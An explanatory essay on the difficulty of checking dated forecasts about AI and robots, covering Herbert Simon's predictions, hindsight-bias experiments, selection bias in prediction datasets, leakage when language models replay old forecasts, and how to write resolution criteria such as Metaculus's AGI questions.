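# Why robot and AI forecasts are hard to check: hindsight, and changes that arrive without a clear date

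## What checking a forecast requires

People have published dated forecasts about thinking machines since at least 1950, when the mathematician Alan Turing estimated how well a computer would be able to pass for a human by the year 2000. Many of those dates have now gone by. To check a forecast, someone has to find what the forecaster said, find out what happened, and decide whether the two match. This is routine for a forecast of next year's GDP. For robots and artificial intelligence (AI), it tends to end in an argument, often almost entirely about what the words meant rather than what any machine did.

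A forecast here is a statement about a future event or quantity, recorded before anyone knew the outcome. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) uses a broader definition that covers every falsifiable statement about future AI, including claims that something is impossible and claims of the form "if this, then that". Two dated forecasts by the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon turn out very differently, although a date seems to make a forecast easy to check.

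### Two predictions by Herbert Simon

On 14 November 1957 Simon gave a banquet address in Pittsburgh to the Operations Research Society of America. He had prepared it with his colleague Allen Newell, and it was published the next year as Simon and Newell (1958), *Heuristic Problem Solving*. Simon made four predictions for the following ten years, which Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reproduces. A computer would "be the world's chess champion, unless the rules bar it from competition", discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, and write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of qualitative statements.

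People remember Simon's chess prediction because the event he predicted has a clear date. In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, then the world's top player, over six games. Simon had predicted a win within ten years, a period that ended in November 1967, so he was off by thirty years. Put as a ratio, it took forty years instead of ten, so he was off by a factor of 4. *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois, 2002) cites a magazine interview in which Simon himself used the ratio. It dates the interview to 1994, three years before the match, so either Simon was projecting when a computer would win or some detail of the story is wrong.

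Even this clear case required judgment, because Deep Blue never held the title. In October 1997 a mailing-list post, *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, called the prediction "arguably" fulfilled but noted that the match was not for the championship. Crocker (1997) replied that the claim would have to wait another few years, because IBM's team had built the machine specifically to beat Kasparov and it would probably have lost in the preliminary rounds of a real championship cycle. The objection could only have added a few years to a thirty-year error, and it stopped mattering when later programs became much stronger than any human.

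Retellings of Simon's prediction have caused more confusion than the dispute. Rapaport (1998), a computer scientist who wrote to Simon asking where the prediction had appeared in print, remembered it as a forecast that a computer would "beat" the champion, which requires winning a match, rather than the title Simon predicted. An encyclopedia entry, *A Prediction Ahead of its Time*, says the computer would beat "a grand master", a much easier test that programs passed well before 1997. A recollection on the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* page dates the speech to 1956 and calls it a presidential address instead of a banquet speech. Checking a retelling instead of the original can therefore change the deadline, the predicted event and how wrong the forecast appears.

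Simon's other famous prediction is that machines would "be capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". People often date it to 1965, the year Simon's *The shape of automation for men and management* (1965) came out. But the library record for that book lists a 1960 edition under another title, *The New Science of Management Decision*, and Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down the originals of many early AI predictions, dates the sentence to 1960. The deadline was therefore 1980, and a checker who starts from 1965 will set it five years too late.

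The passage around Simon's prediction matters more than the date. Simon was predicting what machines would be technologically able to do, and he expected people to keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment or serving customers face to face. Comparative advantage depends on relative skill. Langlois quotes Simon's illustration from a companion essay of 1960: if computers are a thousand times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic but only a hundred times faster than stenographers at dictation, a firm should employ fewer bookkeepers and more stenographers. Widespread human employment in 1980 therefore does not refute the prediction, which has to be checked against what machines could do.

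Simon's forecast can't be given a clear date because he didn't specify what would count as "any work". The hardest job sets the date, but he never listed the jobs. He also didn't say whether one machine had to do everything or a thousand machines could share the work, how well or at what price they had to do it, or whether one laboratory demonstration per job would be enough. Each choice gives a different year. Langlois found the same problem with a similar prediction, that computers would duplicate the brain's problem-solving within a decade. Writing in 2002, he concluded that this "may or may not have happened yet", depending on what one counts as duplicating. A checker can still say that "any work" was false in 1980, since no sensible reading makes it true, but can't say whether Simon was wrong by thirty years or by a hundred.

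### The parts of a check

Checking a forecast first requires its original wording, which is sometimes missing. In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach reported in *Life* magazine that Marvin Minsky, another founder of AI research, expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average human in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it as soon as he saw it in print. Muehlhauser collected reasons to doubt Darrach, including a researcher's complaint that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or out of context, and Darrach's calling Alan Turing "Ronald". Minsky may have said something of the kind, but a checker who scores him on that sentence is relying on Darrach's account of it.

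Checking a forecast also requires resolution criteria, which are the written conditions and named sources of evidence for judging it. Resolution is the decision about whether the event happened and, if so, when. The grader is the person or program that makes that decision. Simon supplied no resolution criteria for chess beyond the word "champion", so every later grader has had to invent some, and Crocker's were stricter than most.

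The grader then needs evidence about the outcome and a date for it. Chess provides both, since the games are on record and the match ended on a particular day. Next, the grader scores the forecast by how far off it was. If the forecast gave a date, the score can be the error in years. If it gave a probability, the score is a penalty that grows with the gap between that probability and what happened. Simon gave no probability, so his forecast can only be scored by the error in years.

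A forecaster's score means little unless it is compared with that of a baseline, a simple forecasting rule such as continuing the trend. For computer chess, the crudest baseline is "no computer champion within ten years", which would have beaten Simon's 1957 forecast. Anyone repeating it every year would have been right until 1987, and then wrong just when the answer started to matter. A baseline can therefore be accurate but useless for planning, so losing to one does not necessarily make a forecaster less useful.

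Many of the forecasts people most want to check concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely AI that matches people across most mental tasks. Armstrong and colleagues recommend the term as less ambiguous than plain "AI", which earlier writers used for the same thing. The term is still so ambiguous that there is no agreed test for AGI, so forecasts of it usually lack criteria for judging whether they came true.

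### Why old long-range forecasts teach so little

Sixty-odd years of predictions have not produced a decent record of how well long-range forecasting works. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) investigated how accurate forecasts reaching ten years or more ahead tend to be, on behalf of Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation now called Coefficient Giving. He read the existing studies, commissioned a new one, and found seven reasons why it was hard to learn much from any of them.

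The most basic obstacle to checking a forecast is imprecise wording. According to a 1964 forecast, automation would advance from "many menial robot services" to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Muehlhauser asks three questions that this wording leaves open: how many services count as "many", how widely people would have to use them, and whether a machine that did well only on IQ tests would qualify.

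Precise wording doesn't help if nobody collected the numbers. A 1967 forecast put the American population aged 14 and over at about 232 million by 2000. The commissioned study found two sources to check it against, but they disagreed substantially, and one of them counted from age 15. In AI, Simon's prediction about psychology has the same problem. To say whether "most theories" had become programs by 1967, a grader would need a count of the theories then in use, and probably nobody kept one.

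Forecasters also rarely say how sure they are. In the earliest survey of AI researchers that Muehlhauser found, from 1972, 67 British and American computer scientists estimated when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level. About 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years, and 42% said more than 50. The surveyors don't seem to have asked how confident they were. By 1992, the first group had turned out to be wrong. Anyone in it who had thought "within 20 years" was barely more likely than not made a much smaller mistake than someone who had been certain, but the survey results don't distinguish between the two.

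Checking a forecast also requires a baseline, which is often missing. Without a simple forecast on the same questions for comparison, nobody can tell whether a forecaster built a good record by sticking to easy ones. For AI, the obvious baseline is the guess of someone with no special knowledge. Armstrong and Sotala gathered 95 predictions of when AI would arrive and found that experts' answers were indistinguishable from everyone else's, with 15 to 25 years ahead the most common prediction. This casts doubt on the value of the experts' knowledge, but the comparison covers only the dates people gave, not how accurate those dates proved.

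Muehlhauser's fifth reason is that forecasters had little incentive to be accurate. As far as he could tell, even the best-known long-range studies he had seen never went back to check their forecasts. The mathematician I. J. Good's forecasts are an example of the problem. In 1959 Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or between about 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he gave 1978, "for what it is worth", as the date of an explosion in machine-driven science. In 1965 he thought an "ultraintelligent machine" more probable than not before the end of the century, and in 1970 he moved the date to about 1994, give or take ten years. Good was unusually careful to give ranges, but he was free to change both the date and the event he was forecasting, and nobody was tracking his accuracy.

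Even if a study found that some forecasters were better than others, it usually couldn't show why, because hardly any studies were designed to isolate a cause. Armstrong and colleagues compare the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which launched AI as a field, with the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's criticisms of it in the 1960s. They argue that the Dartmouth scientists should have been more reliable by every reasonable measure available at the time, but Dreyfus did far better. We can't tell from one pair of cases whether his philosophical training helped, or his distance from the field, or just pessimism in a period when pessimistic forecasts happened to be right.

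The last obstacle is that past forecasts may not resemble the ones somebody needs today. In a collection of 65 published forecasts of human-level AI, Muehlhauser found that 46 came from only three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and the people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. A pattern in the collection may therefore reflect only those groups. The psychologist Philip Tetlock's forecasting research comes closest to avoiding the other obstacles, but his questions were mostly about topics such as elections and economic growth, and mostly covered periods of a few years or less.

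Which of these obstacles matter depends on the task. Someone who only wants to know whether Simon was right about chess has to resolve problems with the wording and the evidence, but can ignore the other five obstacles. Comparing forecasters fairly also requires probabilities and baselines. Muehlhauser wanted to know whether his own organisation should trust its long-range forecasts, which is the most demanding use. His pessimism is about that use, and he doesn't claim that no old forecast can be checked.

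### Wrong, too vague, or impossible to establish

People who complain about bad forecasts tend to run three different failures together.

A forecast is simply wrong when its meaning is clear enough, its date has passed, and the evidence is against it. Simon's chess prediction was wrong in November 1967. His exception about the rules doesn't change this, because no program that year played well enough for the rules to matter.

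A forecast can be so vague that people who agree on all the facts still disagree about whether it came true. Simon's music prediction has this problem. In the same speech, he mentioned that ILLIAC, a computer at the University of Illinois, was already composing, and that a competent judge had told him the result was aesthetically interesting. The prediction had more or less come true when he made it if one competent judge is enough, but it could stay unfulfilled indefinitely if critics in general have to agree. Vagueness about quantity causes the same problem in forecasts of technologies that spread gradually. A 1964 forecast was for a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. Muehlhauser points out that, because the internet grew steadily, this comes true in different decades depending on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people.

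A forecast can also be clearly worded but impossible to check because the evidence is missing, as with the one about Americans aged 14 and over. A grader can tell this problem from vagueness by imagining a complete record of everything that happened, which would settle the population forecast but not the argument over ILLIAC's music. A forecaster can prevent vagueness only by writing better criteria at the start, whereas a grader can sometimes find missing evidence decades later. Searching for evidence about a vague forecast wastes effort, and the grader may start to read the forecast in the light of the result. That can lead to hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was more predictable, or more firmly predicted, than it was.

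The way a grader labels predictions can greatly change a forecaster's record, even when everyone agrees on what computers could do in 1967. According to Langlois, Simon held that all his predictions had come true except the one about chess. If he meant the 1957 list, his record was three out of four. A hostile grader who counts every unproven prediction as a miss could score it zero out of four. Another grader could exclude the music prediction as too vague, the psychology prediction as uncountable, and the theorem prediction because there is no agreement on what "important" means. That would leave only chess, for a record of zero out of one.

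## Recovering what was predicted, without hindsight

Anyone who grades an old prediction already knows how things turned out. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how that knowledge affects judgment and have found that people generally can't set it aside, even when they try.

### What knowing the outcome does

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of psychologist Baruch Fischhoff's 1975 paper, describes three experiments. In the first, students read a passage of about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a last sentence that presented one of four possible outcomes as true, so three of the four got a false ending. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the passage.

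| Outcome of the Gurkha war | Average estimate with no ending given | Average estimate from students given this ending |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment with four events, which gave him 24 comparisons like the ones in the table. The estimate rose in all 24, by 10.8 percentage points on average. False endings also raised the estimate, so the students weren't just recognising real history.

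Some of the rise could be reasonable, since a student who hears that the Gurkhas won may learn something about mountain warfare. To address this, Fischhoff asked new students in his second experiment to answer as they would have if they had not known the ending. They still rated the ending they had read as more likely than uninformed students did in 13 of 16 cases, by 9.2 points on average. In the third experiment, students guessed how other students who didn't know the ending had answered, and the average gap was 8.7 points. Telling students to ignore the outcome therefore removed very little of its effect. A grader who tries to judge a 1960s forecast by the standards of the 1960s also has to set aside a known outcome.

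Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, tested people's memory of their own forecasts. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Israeli students gave probabilities for fifteen possible outcomes of each trip, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once, or the Americans and Soviets agreeing on a joint space programme. Between two weeks and several months after the trips, the researchers unexpectedly asked the students to recall these probabilities, or to reconstruct any they had forgotten. The students then marked which events they believed had happened, and often disagreed with one another and with the press.

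For events they believed had happened, about three quarters of the students mostly remembered giving higher probabilities than they had. The share was 67% when the two questionnaires were two weeks apart and 84% when they were three to six months apart, although that difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. To estimate the size of the bias, Fischhoff and Beyth fitted a line to the typical answers, in which the remembered probability was about 54 percentage points plus 0.37 times the original one. On that line, a student who had given an event a 30% chance would remember saying about 65%. The line is only a rough guide, because some of its points rest on five or fewer answers.

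For events they believed had not happened, only 57% of the students remembered giving lower probabilities than they actually had, which could easily be chance. So the study gives good reason to distrust a forecaster's memory of a prediction if the predicted robot arrived, but weaker reason if it didn't.

Later research supports the effect but suggests it is moderate. In 2004 Rebecca Guilbault and colleagues pooled 95 studies of hindsight bias and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations, which puts the typical person who knows the outcome at about the 65th percentile of people who don't. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated Fischhoff's second experiment with 890 people and found a larger effect, 0.60. But *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page from FORRT, a project that tracks replications, also lists two failed replications,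 from 2024 and 2025. Some graders may therefore show little bias, but a checker can't know which ones.

Hindsight bias may also be partly a side effect of learning. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* describes a 2023 study in which people who learned the true values of some objects recalled their earlier guesses as closer to the truth than they had been. They also got better at estimating the values of new objects. If the bias accompanies learning, telling graders to be more careful is unlikely to help much.

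### How hindsight distorts a check of an AI forecast

Hindsight bias can affect a person's memory of a forecast, their sense that the outcome was inevitable, or their sense that someone could have foreseen it. These effects can occur separately. For example, someone may correctly remember giving a machine a 20% chance of arriving and still feel that it was inevitable.

Faulty memory matters most when the forecaster is the source. Minsky recalled, in an interview published in 1997, that around 1970 he had agreed with his colleague John McCarthy that an intelligent machine would take "from four to four hundred years". The earliest record Muehlhauser found of Minsky endorsing that range is from 1981. In 1967 Minsky had written that "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". He may have held both views, since they don't strictly contradict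 each other, but a grader would score them very differently. The Nixon study suggests that memory drifts the other way when the predicted advance does arrive. If an AI breakthrough came by 2020, someone who had thought in 2015 that it was possible would tend to recall having expected it.

A grader who feels that an outcome was inevitable reads a forecast differently. Fischhoff also asked his students to rate, on a seven-point scale, how relevant each sentence of the passage was to the outcome. One sentence reported that the British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students told of a British victory rated it 5.78, while those told of a Gurkha victory rated it 4.11. A grader reading a long, vague forecast will likewise notice the sentences that fit what happened and take them for its main point.

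Hubert Dreyfus's 1965 criticism of AI shows how hard it is to avoid hindsight when interpreting a forecast. Dreyfus often wrote that some task was impossible for a "digital computer". Muehlhauser argues that, elsewhere in the same report, Dreyfus made clear that he meant a digital computer programmed with the methods of the time. Read literally, such a claim is false if any program on a digital computer ever does the task. On Muehlhauser's reading, it was a largely correct criticism of 1960s methods. That reading is probably right, but a grader could also choose it only because it came true. To tell whether the choice was based on hindsight, a reviewer can check which sentences from 1965 support the reading.

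Hindsight can make a difficult prediction look easy. Muehlhauser guessed that he would have found Dreyfus's report persuasive in 1965, but admitted that he would never know what it was like to read it without knowing the next fifty years of AI. Courts face the same problem. *Looking Backward and Forward* (Bernstein and colleagues, 2016) describes how an Italian court convicted earthquake experts of manslaughter in 2012 for failing to warn of a quake that killed about 300 people, on the view that they should have known. An appeal court later cleared the scientists. When people judge old forecasts with hindsight, they give too little credit to forecasters who were right when the question was open and blame those who were reasonably wrong too much. A checker can correct for this by finding out what other informed people were forecasting at the time.

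### When "right but early" is fair

Even when a forecast is on record, the forecaster can still argue about what it meant. Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) describes nearly 300 experts who had forecast political and economic events, and how they explained confident forecasts that failed. Some said that the conditions they had attached to the forecast were never met, or that an outside shock interfered. Others said that the event almost happened, that politics is too random for anyone to forecast, or that unlikely things sometimes happen. Some said they had made the right mistake, because the opposite one would have been worse. Others said they were right about the event and wrong only about the timing.

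Any of these can be true, but Tetlock was suspicious because experts used them so selectively. Experts whose forecasts had failed found reasons to discount the result, while those who had been right rarely conceded that they had almost been wrong.

People usually defend missed AI forecasts as "right but early", since few expect the technology to get worse. Suppose someone had predicted every year from 1957 to 1996 that a computer would beat the world chess champion within five years. Deep Blue did so in 1997, so the first thirty-five forecasts were wrong and the last five were right. A grader who accepts "right but early" would count all forty as right.

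The defence that a forecast was wrong only about timing is fair when the forecaster said beforehand that the date was rough. I. J. Good's 1959 range for a really useful artificial brain ended in 1989. If one had appeared in 1992, it would have been petty to mark him simply wrong. The defence is also fair for any part of a forecast that doesn't depend on the date. Simon deserves credit for predicting that computers would become good enough at chess, which some people doubted, but not for his ten-year deadline.

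Calling a forecast "early" isn't fair when the event still hasn't happened. It assumes that the event will happen, which is a new forecast and needs a new date. A grader can also test for favouritism by asking whether the forecaster would accept the same excuse from an opponent. Someone who predicted in 1990 that no computer would beat the world chess champion before 2000 could equally claim to have been right except for being three years off.

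### Which predictions survive to be checked

Even a fair grader can grade only the predictions that somebody kept. If a forecaster makes twenty predictions, each with a 15% chance of coming true, about three will come true. A biography that quotes only those three will make the forecaster look much more accurate than they were.

Critics of AI, by contrast, still quote Simon and Minsky because their predictions failed so badly, while cautious statements from the same years are forgotten. Muehlhauser found one in a well-known 1960 paper by the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider. It cited an estimate that machines wouldn't do much militarily significant thinking on their own until 1980. Licklider hoped that people and computers would have about 15 years of productive partnership before then, but added that "the 15 may be 10 or 500". As far as Muehlhauser could tell, most early AI publications gave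 no timeline.

People who expect AI soon also have more reason to speak up. *Publication biases toward shorter predictions*, by the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, points out that people tend to state beliefs they think others don't share. People who expect little to change for a century rarely contact a journalist to say so. Optimists may also be more likely to enter the field. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* estimates that this makes the recorded predictions too early by "roughly decades", while the group puts the bias from publicity at less than ten years.

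Armstrong and Sotala's database is the best-known attempt to collect AI predictions beyond the famous quotations. For their 2012 paper, *How We're Predicting AI*, Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter searched the literature and gathered 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave some sort of date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to a single year. He took the midpoint if a forecaster gave a range, and the median expert's date if a source reported many experts' opinions. If a forecast concerned something a little below or above human level, he used its date unchanged.

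The most common forecast, made in more than a third of cases, put AI 15 to 25 years away, which is far enough off that the forecaster's career will be over before anyone checks. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the idea that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12 fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

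Their most quoted finding, that experts' dates looked like everyone else's, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published spreadsheet had no column for whether someone was an expert. It did have a column for how each person had arrived at the date, and exactly 62 predictions were labelled "expert authority". The paper had the same number of experts, suggesting that this label had been used to identify them. Good and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, among others, were therefore counted as experts for some predictions and non-experts for others. Brad Darrach, the *Life* journalist whose Minsky quotation is doubtful, was counted as an expert. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was an error.

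Armstrong then counted the predictions again with the forecasters properly grouped. Among AGI researchers, 54% of predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% among other AI researchers and 13% among people who were neither researchers nor futurists. The groups are small, but their predictions seem to differ. The database therefore no longer supports the claim that expertise makes no difference to the date people predict, and it never showed whether expertise makes that date more accurate.

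Another of the paper's comparisons is weaker than it looks. Armstrong and Sotala found that 15 failed predictions had much the same spread as the rest, and suggested that newer predictions might share the old errors. But a prediction can only have failed if its date has passed, so the failed ones were bound to be mostly short-range. As AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* notes, comparing failed predictions with the rest isn't the same as comparing old predictions with new ones.

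The sample also had problems. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes cutting it from 95 entries to 65, mainly by removing duplicates, survey summaries, repeated predictions by one person within ten years, and entries that weren't about general AI. The median date stayed at 2030. The coding was more of a problem. If one person says AI will arrive "in about 100 years" and another says "within about 100 years", they probably mean nearly the same thing, but the midpoint rule can put them 50 years apart. When AI Impacts recoded every entry as the date when the statement implied AI would be more likely than not, the median was 2037.

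Removing duplicates can't restore predictions that nobody found. Muehlhauser points out that the contractors who searched for predictions worked with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had created the website where most of one large batch of interviews appeared. Searchers with friends in mainstream machine learning might have found different predictions. The dataset's six earliest predictions, all from before 1980, put AI less than the typical 30 years away, yet in a 1972 survey of computer scientists, 42% of respondents expected it to take more than 50 years. People who judge early AI by its surviving public statements will think the field was more optimistic than it was.

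### What a checker can do about it

A check should start with a dated copy of the forecast. Fischhoff and Beyth also asked some students who had made no forecasts before Nixon's trips to reconstruct what they would have said, and those students showed about the same bias as the ones who had written numbers down. So making a forecast explicit doesn't protect the forecaster's memory of it unless the forecaster rereads the original. The copy should include the surrounding pages, since the meaning of Simon's "any work" depended on what he wrote about comparative advantage just after it.

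The next step is to list all of a person's predictions from a chosen source, such as one book or one year's columns, before checking any of them. Brooks does this for himself with a yearly scorecard of dated predictions. Indirect evidence supports using complete lists. AI Impacts found that surveys, which ask everyone in a group, tended to give dates something like a decade later than voluntary statements by similar people. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues studied the field as a whole by surveying 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals, rather than relying on volunteers' public statements. They also checked whether the people who replied differed from those who didn't.

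Forecasters shouldn't grade their own predictions. Armstrong and colleagues had volunteers assess predictions by the futurist Ray Kurzweil and concluded that his own grading was very inaccurate. Ideally the graders also wouldn't know who made the prediction, which Armstrong and Sotala recommend for predictions by non-experts. When that isn't possible, they suggest asking whether the prediction would be as convincing coming from the Archbishop of Canterbury, Warren Buffett or the Unabomber. They didn't test this advice. Hiding the name should reduce bias from loyalty or dislike, but it can't reduce hindsight, because the grader still knows what happened. Fischhoff's second experiment suggests that asking graders to forget what happened doesn't help. It is safer to have one person write down what would count as fulfilment, using only the old text, and another compare that with the evidence.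 The first person will still know roughly how AI turned out, but will have to commit to a meaning before anyone looks up the details.

Finally, graders can write down how things could have gone otherwise. In 1977 Paul Slovic and Fischhoff found that people showed less hindsight bias about scientific results when they first had to explain how the opposite result might have come about. Someone grading forecasts of the 1997 chess match could ask what would have happened if IBM had cancelled the project. But the list should be short. In 2002 Lawrence Sanna and colleagues asked people to list either two or ten ways an event could have turned out differently. Those asked for ten showed more bias, apparently because struggling to think of so many convinced them that the outcome had been inevitable.

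### Language models that have read the outcome

People who check old forecasts increasingly use language models to read them, or to "replay" them by asking a model what it would have predicted at the time. A replay could provide the baseline that most old forecasts lack, but the training data of a model trained on text up to 2025 covers nearly everything that happened before then, a problem researchers call leakage. For example, someone might ask such a model to estimate, as of January 2015, the chance that a computer would beat a top Go player by 2020. Its training data contains thousands of accounts of the program AlphaGo doing so in 2016.

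Telling a model to ignore everything after the chosen date fails, as the same instruction did with Fischhoff's students. *The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) found that models could recall past economic figures from their training period even when instructed to respect a historical cutoff. Removing names and dates from the text didn't reliably work either, because the models could often infer what had been removed. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li and colleagues, 2026) compared models trained before an event with models that were only instructed to answer as if they had been. The instructed models remained much too accurate, even when their written reasoning never mentioned anything after the cutoff. A checker therefore can't rule out leakage in a replay by reading the model's explanation.

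Searching the web makes hindsight harder to avoid, even with a date filter. El Lahib and colleagues (2026) tested a search engine's filter for pages published before a given date. For about seven in ten questions, the filtered results still included at least one page with substantial later information, and for about four in ten, a page revealed the answer. Later information can get past the filter when website owners update old pages without changing the date, or when a 2015 article carries a sidebar of this week's headlines.

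The choice of test questions can leak the answers even when a model has no knowledge of the outcomes. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in test sets that contain only resolved questions. If a test set compiled in 2026 includes "Will a robot do this job by 2040?", the answer must be yes, because the question could only have resolved early if a robot had already done the job. A model could therefore score well on long-range AI questions by always predicting success.

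A replay is least affected by hindsight when it uses documents saved at the time and a model whose training ended before the event. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (He et al., 2025) describes a series of models trained only on text available up to successive dates. They predicted the next day's stock returns from news about as well as a much larger ordinary model, which suggests that leakage of later information gave the ordinary model little advantage on that task. Leakage probably matters more for famous AI milestones, because people have written far more about them than about any one company's share price on a given day.

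## Turning a loose prediction into a question with an answer

Even with a saved copy of a forecast, a checker still has to decide what would make its words true. Ronald Howard, a founder of decision analysis, described the clarity test for this in *Decision Analysis* (1988). The test involves an imaginary clairvoyant who can read every future newspaper and measuring instrument but adds no judgement of their own. A forecast passes if the clairvoyant could say whether the event happened without asking what the forecaster meant.

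"A computer will beat the reigning world chess champion in a match by the end of 1967" comes close to passing the clairvoyant test. "Household robots will be common by 2030" fails because a clairvoyant who knew what every machine in every home did on every day of 2030 would still have to ask whether a robot vacuum cleaner counts.

### Rewriting the sentence

The first step is to define "robot". If robot vacuum cleaners count, the forecast may already have been true when the forecaster made it, so they presumably meant something more capable. One reasonable choice is a machine that moves around the home by itself and does at least two of three chores: washing up, folding laundry and tidying. The definition also has to specify whether a robot counts if a worker steers it over the internet.

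The forecaster should also specify which country's households count, since a robot could be common in the United States, which has about 130 million households, and rare in India. A robot that broke months ago and sits in a cupboard probably shouldn't count, so the question should be about use in the past month instead of ownership.

A checkable forecast has to give a number for "common". If it means 10% of American households, the forecast comes true when 13 million homes have a working robot, and at 50% it takes 65 million. As with "wide access" in the 1964 forecast, the choice can change when the forecast comes true by years.

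Someone also has to measure the share. *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up*, a guide from the forecasting company FutureSearch, advises deciding what event counts and naming the document that would prove it. Manufacturers' sales figures would be easy to find, but they include robots that have broken and robots in offices. A household survey would measure household ownership more directly, but it has sampling error. If the true share is exactly 10%, a random sample of 2,000 households will usually give a figure between about 8.7% and 11.3%, so luck could decide the question. The criteria can prevent an argument by stating that the published figure decides the answer, though they can't remove the luck.

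"By 2030" could mean the first day of that year or the last. If the number of robots doubles every year, a share of 6% in January becomes 12% in December, and the two readings give opposite answers for any threshold between those figures.

The original sentence has no probability either. "Will be" sounds certain, but people often write that way about things they think merely likely. Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012), in *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*, point out that research on forecasting is effectively limited to clear forecasts with numerical probabilities, and they try to extend it by inferring probabilities for the rest. An inferred number is partly the reader's, so it is better to ask the forecaster while that is still possible. Suppose this one answers 15%. The sentence has now become:

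> Will at least 10% of US households in a national survey report using, in the past month, a robot that moves around the home by itself and does at least two of these chores: washing up, folding laundry, tidying? Robots that a person steers remotely do not count. The survey must interview at least 2,000 randomly chosen households between July and December 2030. The answer comes from the first such survey by a government agency or university. If nobody publishes one by the end of 2031, the question is void. The forecast probability is 15%.

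The clairvoyant could answer this. But the question depends on what owners report, and some won't know whether a worker is steering their robot. It is also narrower than the original prediction, so a forecaster who was thinking of Japan could fairly object to it.

### Strict and lenient readings

When a checker can't ask the forecaster what they meant, it is safer to write two versions of the prediction than to treat one as correct. The lenient version uses the reasonable reading most favorable to the forecaster, and the strict version uses the most demanding reading the words allow.

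| | Lenient reading | Strict reading |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | Does at least one chore other than vacuuming or mowing | Does most of the chores a paid cleaner would do |
| Households | Those of at least one rich country | Those of all rich countries taken together |
| Share | 10% | 50% |
| Deadline | 31 December 2030 | 1 January 2030 |

Any outcome that satisfies the strict reading should also satisfy the lenient one. The forecast came true if both readings are true, and it failed if both are false. If only the lenient reading is true, the answer depends on what the forecaster meant, and the checker can name the ambiguous word.

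The lenient reading must also exclude anything that was already true when the forecaster wrote the sentence, because otherwise the forecast would only describe the present. The table therefore leaves out vacuum cleaners and lawnmowers.

Both readings have to be written down before anyone looks at the outcome. The table has four rows with two options each, so it allows sixteen possible meanings, and someone who knows the outcome can usually find one that gives the verdict they want. This needn't be dishonest, since a grader who knows that 12% of South Korean homes have a dishwashing robot may sincerely feel that "common" always meant 10%. Writing the readings down first is still easy for a forecast about 2030, because nobody knows the outcome yet.

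### Precise criteria that drift from the claim

A question can pass the clarity test and still not address what the person asking cares about. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* treats this misalignment as a separate problem from ambiguity. Adding details to make a question less ambiguous can make it more misaligned, because those details weren't in the original claim.

Metaculus, a website that collects and scores forecasts from the public, has two much-quoted questions that show how to make a loose prediction about AGI checkable. Each requires one system to meet four criteria. The weaker question opened in January 2020 as *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*, and its headline now refers to a "weakly general AI system". The stronger one opened that August, and *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested*, a copy on the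 rival site Manifold, reproduces its terms.

| Kind of test | Weak question | Strong question |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio files; one demonstration is enough if Metaculus's administrators consider the test well designed |
| Written questions | Score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, such as Winogrande, or on a comparable set where people score 90% or more | Score at least 75% on every task, and 90% on average, in a question set by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues |
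| Mathematics or programming | Reach the 75th percentile of students on the full mathematics section of an SAT exam from about 2015–2020, using only images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | Solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in the APPS programming benchmark, counting only the first answer |
| Game or physical task | Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms, with the equivalent of less than 100 hours of real-time play | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 car, or an equivalent, from human-readable instructions, using suitable robotic hardware; one demonstration is enough |

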